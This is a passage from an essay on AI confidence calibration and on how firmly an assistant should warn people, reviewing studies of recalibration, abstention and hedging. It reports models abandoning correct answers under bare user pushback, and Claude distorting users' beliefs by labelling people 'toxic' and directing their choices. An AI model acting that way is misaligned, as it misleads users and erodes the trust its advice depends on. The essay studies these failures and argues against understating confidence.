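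Stating confidence in words instead of numbers loses some of the benefit of this training. When Wang and colleagues had the model state its confidence as low, medium or high, the same training gave an ECE of 0.159 on mathematics, compared with 0.086 for numbers, and the AUROC was also lower. This is a drawback of OpenAI's preference for phrases such as "I think" over percentages.

Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma shows how easily this kind of training can fail. The preregistered version used only questions that the model usually got right, so almost every example had a target confidence of about 95%. The model learned to give that number every time, and its AUROC dropped from 0.554 to 0.509. When Cacioli added questions the model usually got wrong, the AUROC rose to 0.774. The new model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time at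 5% and 77.1% of the time at 95%, so it ranked them fairly well, but its confidence levels were too extreme. It also got fewer trivia questions right than before. This version was exploratory, and nobody has yet repeated it.

A better prompt can improve calibration with much less work than retraining. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests prompts that explain what each range of confidence scores means, such as 95 to 100 for "absolutely certain". These prompts improved calibration in every model tested, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. Some older models became less accurate, but the newest ones didn't. The models were judging whether a text was faithful to its source, so the result may not extend to an assistant's confidence in its own advice.

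### Mushrooms and careers are harder to test

Tests of confidence use questions whose answers researchers can check, and they usually ask the model for a numerical confidence rating in a single exchange. Someone asking an assistant for a recipe doesn't ask for a rating. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies in which models had written "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of giving a usable answer, because they had no rule for scoring them, although those replies are closer to how an assistant would normally express doubt.

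Most of the tests also measure confidence in the model's top answer, but a warning often depends on an answer the model rates as unlikely. An assistant might be perfectly calibrated when it says it is 90% sure that some mushrooms are chanterelles, but the forager still wouldn't know how much of the other 10% belongs to deadly species.

Average scores barely change when an assistant misjudges the chance of a rare disaster. Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a basket is deadly at 0.1% when it is really 5%. It would warn only softly, because 0.1% is below the 0.5% threshold for a firm warning, even though 50 of every 1,000 such baskets would be deadly instead of the 1 it expected. The mistake would worsen its Brier score by only 0.049², or about 0.002, which is less than Claude Opus 4.6's score on Confidence Bench typically varied from one run to the next. A test of 200 baskets would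 also be too small to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%, because either rate would usually produce at most one deadly basket.

The conjecture study is perhaps the closest of these tests to the career changer's question, because the model had to predict whether an ambitious project would succeed. But the model was forecasting its own work, and the outcome was known within three weeks. Someone could record an assistant's forecasts for 500 new potters and check after five years how many were still in business. But the assistant would be obsolete by then, and the results still couldn't show how confident it should have been that security matters more than vocation.

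## Whether to scale warnings to an unreliable confidence estimate

If an assistant matches the strength of its warnings to its confidence, errors in its confidence will make its warnings too weak or too strong. For example, a forager who has picked death caps may get only one mild line of warning below the recipe because the assistant put the danger at 0.1%. But an assistant that ignores its estimates has to give the same warning for every basket of mushrooms, and even poor estimates usually carry some information. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra greatly overestimated its chances of solving open problems in mathematics, but its ratings still helped identify the ones it could solve.

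Developers can correct the estimate before the assistant uses it, which removes some of the error and keeps the information, but only if the correction suits the question.

### Correcting the estimate

Recalibration replaces a model's stated probability with one that fits its track record. A common formula works with log-odds, where logit(*p*) means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The corrected probability *p*′ is given by

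logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* logit(*p*)

Developers choose *a* and *b* to fit cases whose outcomes they know. To correct for overconfidence, they use a *b* below 1, which makes extreme estimates less extreme. Changing *a* raises or lowers every estimate.

Suppose the best fit is *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, and the assistant gives a 2% chance that a basket of mushrooms is dangerous. The log-odds of 2% are −3.89. Multiplying by 0.6 gives −2.34, which is a probability of about 9%. Of every 1,000 baskets that the assistant rates at 2%, about 88 would be dangerous, rather than the 20 its estimate implies.

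Suppose also that the feared species makes people very ill but seldom kills them, so a firm warning is worthwhile when the chance of it is above 5%. The assistant would object softly at 2% and firmly at 9%. It could give firm warnings about the same baskets without correcting its estimate, by lowering the threshold to 0.7%, but it would then tell foragers "2%" when the truth was 9%.

In general, correcting overconfidence strengthens warnings about dangers the assistant thinks unlikely and weakens warnings about dangers it thinks almost certain. If an overconfident assistant puts the danger from the mushrooms at 2%, it is too sure that they are safe, and its warning should be stronger. If it is 95% sure that a potter's business will fail, the same correction lowers that to 85%. Suppose this potter finds firm objections so irritating that the assistant should object firmly only when it is at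 least 90% sure. It should now object softly.

Real corrections can be larger than this one. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, corrected GPT-4o's token probabilities on four-option quiz questions. The best fit divided the log-odds between any two options by 4.1, which corresponds to a *b* of about 0.24. That correction would turn a stated 2% chance of poisoning into 28%, though nobody has shown that a correction for quiz answers suits this kind of estimate.

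The correction does not change the ranking of dangers, so an assistant that rates chanterelles as riskier than death caps will still do so.

### When the correction makes things worse

When *a* is zero and *b* is below 1, every estimate moves towards 50%. That may suit quiz questions that the model gets right about half the time, but few baskets contain deadly mushrooms. If only 1 in 1,000 does, an overconfident assistant's estimates may need to move towards 0.1% instead. Keeping *b* at 0.6 and setting *a* to about −2.8 does this. An estimate of 2% then becomes 0.6%, which is too low to justify a firm warning.

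An underconfident model needs a *b* above 1, which makes its estimates more extreme. The table compares the three corrections.

| Stated chance | Towards 50% (*b* = 0.6) | Towards 0.1% (*b* = 0.6) | Away from 50% (*b* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 2% | 9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 95% | 85% | 27% | 99% |

If the assistant is underconfident and its developer corrects it for overconfidence, it will treat a 0.3% danger as a 9% one. This could easily happen, because many models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. A developer who fitted the correction to hard questions could cause many false alarms on easy ones.

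*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested how well a correction to models' confidence estimates carries over between two sets of short factual questions, using 12 versions of small open models. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, corrected that probability, and kept the answer only if the corrected figure exceeded a threshold. With a correction fitted on TriviaQA and a threshold of 75%, the models answered 29% of the PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. A correction fitted on PopQA made them too cautious on TriviaQA, which did less damage. Both sets are trivia, and a question about a photograph of mushrooms differs from them much more than they differ from each other.

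Still, an imperfect correction can be far better than none. In another of Moon's tests, a right answer earned one point and a wrong one lost three. When the model OLMo 3 7B applied a 75% threshold to its uncorrected estimates, it lost 0.887 points per question. A correction based on 100 questions with known answers cut the loss to 0.042, and one based on 200 produced a small gain. Finding 200 baskets that an expert has identified seems feasible, but if only 1 in 1,000 is deadly, those 200 may not include any deadly ones.

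The result can also depend on which number the assistant corrects. Suppose its 5% suspicion is spread evenly over twenty deadly species, at 0.25% each. With *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6, correcting the total gives 15%. Correcting each species separately gives 2.7% each, or 54% in total. The formula is unsafe far outside the range of the data. It would raise a one-in-a-trillion chance that a sourdough starter causes a plague to about 1 in 16 million.

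### Whether models act on their confidence

A good estimate doesn't help if the model ignores it when deciding what to do. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models questions from three tests, ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The prompt offered one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. It also stated the penalty for a wrong answer, which the researchers varied from a fraction of a point to 100 points.

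If the penalty for a wrong answer is λ, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. A model should therefore abstain more as the penalty rises, but these models kept answering almost every question. Their stated confidence also barely changed, which is correct, because a bigger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right.

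On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties (λ) of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini decided whether to answer in line with its own stated confidence only 25.6% of the time. Its average score, divided by 1 + λ to make the penalties comparable, was −0.537. The researchers calculated that the score would have risen to −0.087 if a simple rule outside the model had used its stated confidence to decide when to answer.

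The same rule improved the scores of all ten models on that test, so using a poor estimate was better than ignoring it. But every score was still below zero, which means always abstaining would have been better than either. The models were so overconfident that the rule let through too many wrong answers. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-5-nano was underconfident. Its average confidence was 81%, well below its accuracy, and the rule made its score slightly worse.

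The prompt may have discouraged abstention by asking for "your best answer". In their prompt, Kumaran and colleagues instead warned GPT-4o that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, mostly those on which its confidence had been lower in an earlier round. To test whether low confidence causes abstention, they altered the internal activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. It abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

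GPT-4o also abstained more when the researchers told it to require higher confidence, though it followed the instruction only loosely. When it was 80% confident, it abstained about half the time even if the required level was just 46%.

Moon's results suggest that wording explains much of the difference between these findings. When Moon added a line telling the small models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain", the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold that was supposed to govern abstention from 50% to 90% made almost no difference.

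Training didn't produce dependable behavior either. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, which it hadn't seen in training, the model answered only 1% of the questions. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered more than 93%. If the same happens with warnings, an assistant might stop giving them to anyone who asks for a short reply.

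These studies measured whether models answered quiz questions, not whether they objected to people's plans, and most of the models were small or are now old. But they give developers reason to doubt that an assistant will follow a prompt such as "warn firmly if the danger is above 5%". It would be safer to have separate software correct the assistant's estimate, compare it with the threshold and tell the model how firm to be.

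### Three policies

Even a corrected estimate may be wrong, so the developer still has to decide how closely the force of a warning should follow it. The developer could make force rise smoothly with the estimate, or use a few levels, such as the soft, moderate and firm replies to the forager. Another option is to set a minimum force based on how severe the harm would be, and let confidence affect only the wording.

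The comparison uses the ratio of the estimated chance of harm to the threshold for a firm warning. Under the smooth policy, the objection gets stronger as this ratio rises. Suppose the policy with levels gives a soft objection below 1, a moderate one from 1 to 5 and a firm one above 5, and the minimum is a moderate warning for any danger of death. The correction is the one with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.6. In the traveller's case, it applies only to the chance of a clot, and one clot in ten still leads to disaster.

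| Case | Ratio before correction | Ratio after correction | Level before and after | Minimum for severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basket at 5% | 10 | 29 | Firm, firm | Moderate |
| Apparent chanterelles at 0.1% | 0.2 | 3 | Soft, moderate | Moderate |
| Traveller, 10% chance of a clot | 0.7 | 1.4 | Soft, moderate | Moderate |
| Career changer at 40% | 0.8 | 0.9 | Soft, soft | None |

Scaling smoothly uses all the information in the estimate, so it's the best policy if the correction is right. But if the correction is wrong, the chanterelle picker gets an objection fifteen times as far up the scale as it should be. Estimates also vary from one run to the next, so a forager who sends the same photograph twice may get noticeably different warnings. English has a limited number of grades of insistence, and a reader is unlikely to notice the difference between a warning scaled to a ratio of 10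 and one scaled to 12.

Confidence estimates may not vary enough to support finely graded warnings. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026), 11 models listed the information each question required, rated from 0 to 1 how well supported it was, and answered only if the average rating reached a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 barely reduced the share of questions they answered, from 94.5% to 93.7%. Few average ratings fell between the two cutoffs, so a smooth scale would have had few cases to distinguish in that range.

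If warnings come in only a few levels, most small errors in the confidence estimate leave the warning unchanged. The basket at 5% gets a firm warning with or without the correction. Levels are also easier to check, because a developer can collect the baskets that got a firm warning and count how many were deadly. But near the boundary between two levels, two foragers with almost identical baskets could get very different warnings, one a plain "don't eat these" and the other a mild suggestion to check. Levels also discard detail, which is a loss if the estimates are good.

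A minimum warning based on the severity of the harm protects people when the assistant is wrongly confident that they are safe. An assistant that puts the chance of death caps at 0.1% would still state the danger above the recipe and advise against eating the mushrooms. But if confidence can change only the wording, the forager with the 5% basket gets no stronger an objection than the person with the chanterelles. And since almost any mushroom or long flight could conceivably kill someone, nearly every forager and passenger would get a warning, which leads to the same excess of false alarms as worst-case reasoning. The minimum doesn't help the career changer, because people disagree about how severe the harm would be.

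For deadly harms, a better policy is probably to set a minimum warning that low confidence can't weaken, with a few stronger levels for higher confidence. The minimum should apply only when there is a specific sign of danger, such as a sore calf or something in the photograph that suggests a deadly species. Deciding whether there is such a sign still takes some judgment about probability, but it's easier than telling 0.1% from 2%. For the career changer, the assistant could use a few levels without a minimum and ask about severity instead of assuming it.

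### When the user pushes back

The forager might reply to the warning, "That doesn't sound right to me." If the assistant warns less strongly when it is less confident, and pushback lowers its confidence, users can talk it out of a warning without telling it anything new.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, studied how pushback affects a model's confidence. They asked three open models factual questions, then sent one of eight challenges chosen at random. The challenges included "Are you certain about that?", a claim that most people would disagree, and "That is a stupid response! Think before you answer." Only one of the eight suggested a different answer, and it gave no evidence.

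The researchers measured the confidence of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by the probability it gave to the words of its answer. On one set of questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6.4 percentage points before the challenge and 26.4 afterwards. The gap also grew by more than 10 points on each of the other two sets. Many more answers went from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but the model's confidence didn't reliably fall when a right answer became wrong. Of the conversations in which its confidence rose, 23.7% on average went from a right answer to a wrong one. An assistant that followed only its latest confidence could therefore drop a correct warning and sound more certain than before.

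Two of the three models had much the same problem under most ways of measuring confidence, but Gemma 2 9B did considerably better. All three are small, older models, and the prompt restricted them to answers of one to four words, so they couldn't explain or defend their answers. A current assistant that can give its reasons may well be steadier.

Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by training a small network to estimate confidence from the model's internal activations at each turn. For Llama on the first set of questions, the gap after a challenge dropped to 2.3 points. In their example, the model correctly names Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster and keeps that answer through two challenges, one of them an insult. The network's confidence estimate rises from 65% to 75% over those turns. When the model switches to Henry of Grosmont, the estimate falls to 44%. So the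 activations may still contain useful information about an answer after the model has given in.

An assistant should lower its estimate of the danger only if the user's message is more likely when the danger is absent. Suppose 30% of foragers reply "looks fine to me", whether or not they have death caps. The reply is then no evidence, and the assistant's estimate should stay at 5%. Now suppose the forager describes a smell and texture that are ten times as likely with the edible species. The odds of danger go from 1 in 19 to 1 in 190, or about 0.5%. That is right at the threshold for a firm warning, so the assistant has good reason to soften its warning.

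An experienced picker's disagreement can be weak evidence that the assistant is wrong, because the picker is more likely to object when it is. A bare "Are you sure?" is a fair reason for the assistant to look at the photograph again, but gives it nothing new to look at. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites earlier work in which that question alone made models change answers and lowered their accuracy. It also cites work in which models rarely improved their reasoning without outside feedback.

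Researchers have trouble separating these influences too. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that in some studies a simulated patient reveals more of the case at each turn, so a model that changes its diagnosis may be responding to new clinical information or just to being contradicted. Users may also offer invented evidence. In a study described in *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), fabricated medical sources made models more likely to agree with the user when the sources came with the question, but less likely when they came after the model had answered. A forager who attaches a made-up field guide to the first message may therefore be harder to protect than one who produces it during the argument.

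The assistant can become gentler without changing its mind. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical conversations, counts a model as having given in only if it abandons or substantially retracts the correct claim, so a softer tone or added caveats don't count. That standard seems right for the forager too, up to a point. Once the forager has understood and decided, the assistant can stop repeating "please don't eat these", though it should still put the odds at 1 in 20 if asked again. But a caveat such as "though I may well be wrong" could be deadly here, even if it would be harmless in a quiz.

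Pushback can also bear on how bad failure would be, as well as how likely it is. A potter who replies "I've been poor before and I didn't mind" hasn't shown that the pots will sell, but the reply does suggest that failure would be less bad for this person than the assistant assumed, so the assistant should soften its objection.

### Declining to judge, and asking

When an estimate is too poor to use, the assistant can decline to answer. With a cutoff of 0.9, Şenol's method lowered the share of all questions that models answered wrongly from 13.1% to 8.9%, and the models still answered 87.6% of questions. But the study counted about two thirds of the abstentions as lost value, presumably because the models would have answered those questions correctly.

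Declining to answer is more dangerous when someone is about to act than in a quiz, where silence usually scores zero. If the assistant says only "I can't identify these", the forager still has the mushrooms and may cook them, which is the worst choice available at a 5% risk. The assistant should decline to name the species but still advise against eating the mushrooms.

It also matters why the assistant can't answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) distinguishes doubt about whether an answer is right from doubt about whether the question can be answered as asked, and argues that a model should abstain in either case. If a photograph shows only the mushroom caps, a more capable model might not do better, because the photograph lacks the necessary evidence. The assistant should ask for a picture of the base of the stem, where a death cap has a sac.

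Suppose such a picture shows a sac for 95% of death caps and only 5% of harmless lookalikes. A sac would raise the 5% suspicion to 50%. No sac would lower it to about 0.3%, which is low enough for a soft warning. At these invented rates, about nine in ten foragers would get the soft warning. But if the forager cut the stems and left the bases in the woods, asking for the picture is pointless, and the assistant should just advise against the meal.

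Asking is even more useful when the assistant's doubt is about the user. Microsoft's *Scope services when in doubt*, a design guideline for AI products, recommends asking for clarification or doing less when a system is unsure of someone's goals. In its example, an assistant doesn't know which of two Bills to call, and asking does less harm than calling the wrong one. Asking the career changer "What would make you regret this?" could improve the advice more than any correction to the 40%. The traveller can answer questions about swelling and recent surgery in a minute or two, but because boarding is about to start, the assistant should tell them to get the leg checked before asking anything.

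## How people respond to confident and hedged AI statements

A forager who asks an assistant about mushrooms has to judge how sure it is from its wording. The forager may eat a death cap if the assistant sounds too sure that it is a chanterelle, or ignore a correct warning if the assistant sounds too doubtful.

Experiments on AI confidence have mostly dealt with over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's statement when it is wrong. Hedges can reduce over-reliance, but partly by making people less willing to follow the AI in general, which could be harmful when the AI is right about a danger.

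### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran an early experiment with 404 American crowd workers. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an "AI system". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

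One group saw answers without hedges. Another saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", on half of the answers, and another saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", on half. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was wrong |
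|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The last column shows how much people over-relied on the AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its plain answers did about half as well as people who had no AI. First-person hedges closed less than half of that gap. They significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised overall accuracy, while impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

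Random hedges made people more accurate even though they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. The AI was wrong half the time, so almost any reason to doubt it would have helped. With an AI that is usually right, the same hedges would help users less and might make them less accurate.

An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues gives a rough idea of where the balance lies. When the AI was wrong, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. When the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%. On those figures, impersonal hedges do more good than harm only if at least 44% of the hedged answers are wrong. For first-person hedges, the break-even point is somewhere between a quarter and a third. (This counts every mistake equally, which nobody would do with real medical decisions.)

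Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, describe the result differently, writing that the hedges reduced acceptance "without improving accuracy". That fits one comparison in the original paper, in which people in the hedging groups were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers. But in the main comparison, people who saw first-person hedges were about nine points more accurate than people who saw none.

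The two comparisons may differ because first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system. People who saw them were less keen to use it again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for impersonal hedges) and more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations (21% against 7%). Impersonal hedges had more effect on agreement with the particular answer, which fell from 84.7% on unhedged answers to 70.9% on hedged ones, compared with a fall from 79.5% to 73.4% for first-person hedges.

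This could matter when an assistant warns a forager not to eat some mushrooms. If it says "I'm not very good at identifying mushrooms", the forager might discount the rest of the reply, including the warning. Saying "The photo doesn't show the base of the stem" instead gives a reason to doubt the identification without making the assistant sound generally unreliable. The experiment didn't test wording like this, so this is only a reasonable guess.

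### What models know and what people think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues had people read a model's answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right, then compared those estimates with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of ordinary answers, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal confidence did.

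Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence improved people's estimates of whether the answers were correct. These hedges were more useful than random ones because they helped people tell which answers to doubt.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested other features of a reply in an experiment with 308 people. They varied whether an answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

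People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself, but this result is based on only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Explanations and sources each made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

An explanation could therefore be dangerous for the forager. Explaining why the mushrooms look like chanterelles would probably make a mistaken identification more convincing. An explanation of why they look like death caps should also make a warning more convincing, whether or not the warning is right. If the forager opens it, a link to a good field guide seems more useful.

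### Putting the hedge in the right place

How much a hedge helps depends heavily on which statements are hedged. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people in Britain recorded exchanges in which someone told an AI which puzzle piece to place. Participants judged whether the AI had picked the right piece and chose what to do next. Most participants couldn't see the board, and the AI was right only about 36% of the time.

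| What the AI's message contained | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only | 78% | 79% |
| A precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The description, with hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The description, with hedges when the model was uncertain | 50% | 60% |

The well-placed hedges worked about as well as letting people see the board, but the researchers could place them only because they knew which moves were wrong. A real assistant has to use its own uncertainty, and on the moves in this study, the model's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right moves from wrong ones.

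Its hedges therefore fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Acceptance of those right moves dropped from 87% to 49%, although the numbers are small and the researchers didn't test this difference separately. People also accepted slightly more of the wrong moves without hedges, 62% instead of 56%. That may be chance, or people may have taken the absence of a hedge as a sign that the AI was sure. A forager used to seeing "I'm not certain" might likewise assume the AI is sure when a reply leaves it out.

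Surprisingly, the plain description helped people reject wrong moves without making them reject right ones, and the AI sounded just as confident as before. People could compare the piece it described with the piece the instructions asked for. An assistant can similarly tell the forager "I think I can see white gills and a sac at the base of the stem", because the forager is holding the mushroom and can check.

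More detail about uncertainty isn't always better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested three displays on 192 people, again with eight medical questions and an AI that was wrong on half of them. The first display gave a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. The second shaded individual words in darker red where the model was less certain. The third showed the reasoning as a diagram, with an uncertainty score for the main claim and for each argument for or against it.

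The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% for people who saw no uncertainty information. The diagram had no clear effect on agreement, but people who saw it checked less: they searched the web for 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2%, and clicked fewer of the links. None of the displays made people significantly more accurate.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without leaving the page. If so, people were relying on the model's own uncertainty estimates, which were often too low. Shading a few words may also have made the unshaded words look verified. The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers calculated the uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all of the results. Still, a reply that gives the forager separate percentages for twenty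 deadly species could look more authoritative than "1 in 20" and make the forager less likely to find an expert.

### What people do outside experiments

Participants in experiments know they are being studied, and nothing happens to them if they get a drug interaction wrong. Real conversations avoid both problems, but researchers usually can't tell from them whether the AI was right.

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs of AI answers and user replies, mostly from ChatGPT and similar services. In about three quarters of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could in principle be verified. A language model sorted those replies into accepting, checking (such as "What is your source?") and challenging (such as "The notice says Monday"). Users checked or challenged the answer 28.7% of the time.

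The other 71% may not have trusted the answer, since the records don't show whether anyone checked it elsewhere. The records also leave out people who read an answer and never replied. That group includes the most important case, a forager who closes the chat and starts cooking.

Biswas and Lin found that users were slightly more likely to check a hedged answer than to challenge it, though harder questions could have led to both the hedging and the checking. They also found that 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.33% included a web address. If clickable sources help people spot wrong answers, most of these answers lacked that help.

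Over-reliance can also involve values. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and two other institutions, used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead the user to hand over a value judgment or act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

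The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about them without asking what the users valued. In others, it wrote complete personal messages that users seemed to send unchanged. Some users later regretted sending them, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind. Sharma and colleagues think this may show a conflict between what people like at the time and what is good for them, though it could also show that people often want to defer. Either way, developers can't assume an assistant's advice about values is harmless just because users approve of it.

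The potter might likewise accept a firm judgment about security too easily and thank the assistant for it. Someone might also send a personal message like a resignation letter without changing a word. The assistant can write the letter, but it might leave the reasons for resigning in the potter's own words.

### From answers to warnings

None of these experiments measured whether people heeded a warning. Participants mostly judged answers from an AI that was often wrong, so doubting it was usually a good idea. But someone who doubts a correct warning may go ahead with a dangerous plan.

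Suppose 1,000 foragers have death caps, and the assistant warns all of them. In the 2024 experiment, first-person hedges lowered agreement by about six percentage points. If a hedge lowered the share of foragers who took the advice by six points, another 60 people would eat the mushrooms. But the assistant can't honestly leave out its doubt when it thinks there is only a 5% chance that the mushrooms are death caps.

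The best solution is probably to hedge only the claim about the species and keep the advice firm. This wasn't possible in Kim and colleagues' experiment on medical questions, because the AI's answer was both its claim and its recommendation.

Some evidence suggests that people would treat the doubt as a reason for caution. In the same experiment, 13 participants mentioned that the AI's uncertainty prompted them to search for themselves, and 11 mentioned that it led them to the links the AI provided. Both responses are useful for someone holding an unidentified mushroom. If the assistant says it is unsure of the species and firmly recommends an expert, both statements encourage the forager to get the mushroom checked.

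When an assistant hedges a claim, people could easily come to doubt its advice too. A few participants thought the AI hedged to avoid liability or because its developer had restricted medical advice. A mushroom forager who thinks that may dismiss "I can't be sure, so don't eat them" as a standard disclaimer. The assistant can make this less likely by giving a specific reason, such as "Death caps can look a lot like this, and one meal can destroy your liver."

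*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether people treat doubt differently when more is at stake. The researchers showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most also saw a label, percentage or other sign that the chatbot's confidence was high or low.

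On a five-point scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. Whether the answer was right made about as much difference. People rated medical answers slightly lower than the others, but the effect of stated confidence didn't depend on the topic.

The study gives only weak support for extending this result to warnings, where it would mean that a low stated probability weakens a warning about liver failure roughly as much as one about a stomach ache. Participants rated someone else's conversation and had no plan of their own to drop. The topics differed in more than their stakes, and none of the answers warned of a harm whose severity the researchers varied.

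In a direct test, researchers would show people the same basket of mushrooms and vary the odds, the harm and the advice. The stated chance that the basket contained a poisonous species would be either 1 in 20 or 1 in 2. The poison would cause either a stomach ache or liver failure, and the advice would be either "you might want to check" or "don't eat these". Researchers could then ask people whether they would eat the mushrooms and what they thought the odds were. If firm advice made people less willing to eat the mushrooms without making them overestimate the odds, that would be good evidence for setting the firmness of advice separately from the stated odds.

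Such a test would also measure *r*, the extra share of people who drop a plan because the warning is firm. The earlier calculations assumed 20 in 100, but wording may matter less than that. If *r* were 6 in 100, the threshold for a firm warning to the forager would rise from 0.5% to about 1.7%, still well below the assistant's 5% suspicion. For the traveller, the benefit of a firm "get the leg scanned first" would fall to about 5, less than the assumed downside of 10. With a more realistic downside of 1, the firm warning would still be worth giving.

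### Whether to compensate for over-trust

If people tend to trust an AI more than they should, an assistant could state less confidence than it has. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and its users typically add ten percentage points to whatever it tells them. If it said "70%", they would end up 80% sure.

The best argument for doing this is that communication is supposed to give people accurate beliefs. A speaker who knows that a listener will misunderstand a sentence shouldn't use it just because it is literally true. Anthropic's rule against "conveying" more or less confidence than Claude has could also support this, if what Claude conveys is what the user ends up believing.

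But the assistant would be telling users something false. It thinks the probability is 80% and says it is 70%. Anthropic also wants Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes, and a user who asked "Is that your real estimate?" would have to hear either a lie or an admission that it wasn't. (Correcting an overconfident estimate is different, because the corrected figure is the assistant's best estimate.)

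If an assistant understates its confidence, people may not end up with more accurate beliefs, because they interpret the number differently. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and one took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked its answer. Suppose half of users believe the number they see and half add ten points. If the assistant is 80% confident and says so, they believe 80% and 90%. If it says 70% instead, they believe 70% and 80%. The average error is five points either way, but the lower number misleads the users who take it at face value.

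Users could also learn that the assistant understates its confidence and adjust for it, and then the assistant would have to understate it even more. A doctor who read the forager's conversation later couldn't tell how much the assistant had understated its confidence.

It isn't clear whether a cautious warning should state a higher or a lower probability of harm. Warren and colleagues suggest that AI systems should lean towards stating low confidence, because people's trust fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong. That makes sense when an assistant identifies mushrooms as chanterelles. But if it lowers its stated probability that the mushrooms are deadly from 5% to 3%, it also raises its stated probability that they are safe from 95% to 97%. Raising the 5% to 10% would protect more foragers, but it would exaggerate the risk.

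An assistant can do a lot to reduce over-trust without misstating its estimate. It can choose between equally accurate wordings and put the doubt where the forager will notice it. It can also say what the estimate is based on, as in "I've only seen one photo, and it doesn't show the base of the stem." Sources and checkable descriptions look especially promising, because in the experiments they made people more skeptical of wrong answers without making them reject right ones. The potter may give too much weight to the assistant's opinion about security, so the assistant can keep that opinion to itself unless asked.

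People will probably still over-trust the assistant somewhat when it hedges. In the 2024 experiment, even people who saw first-person hedges got fewer than half of the questions right when the AI was wrong. But the assistant can change its advice without changing its stated confidence. If it expects the forager to treat "probably chanterelles" as permission to cook them, it can add, "That isn't nearly sure enough to eat them."

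## Conditional warnings in general practice

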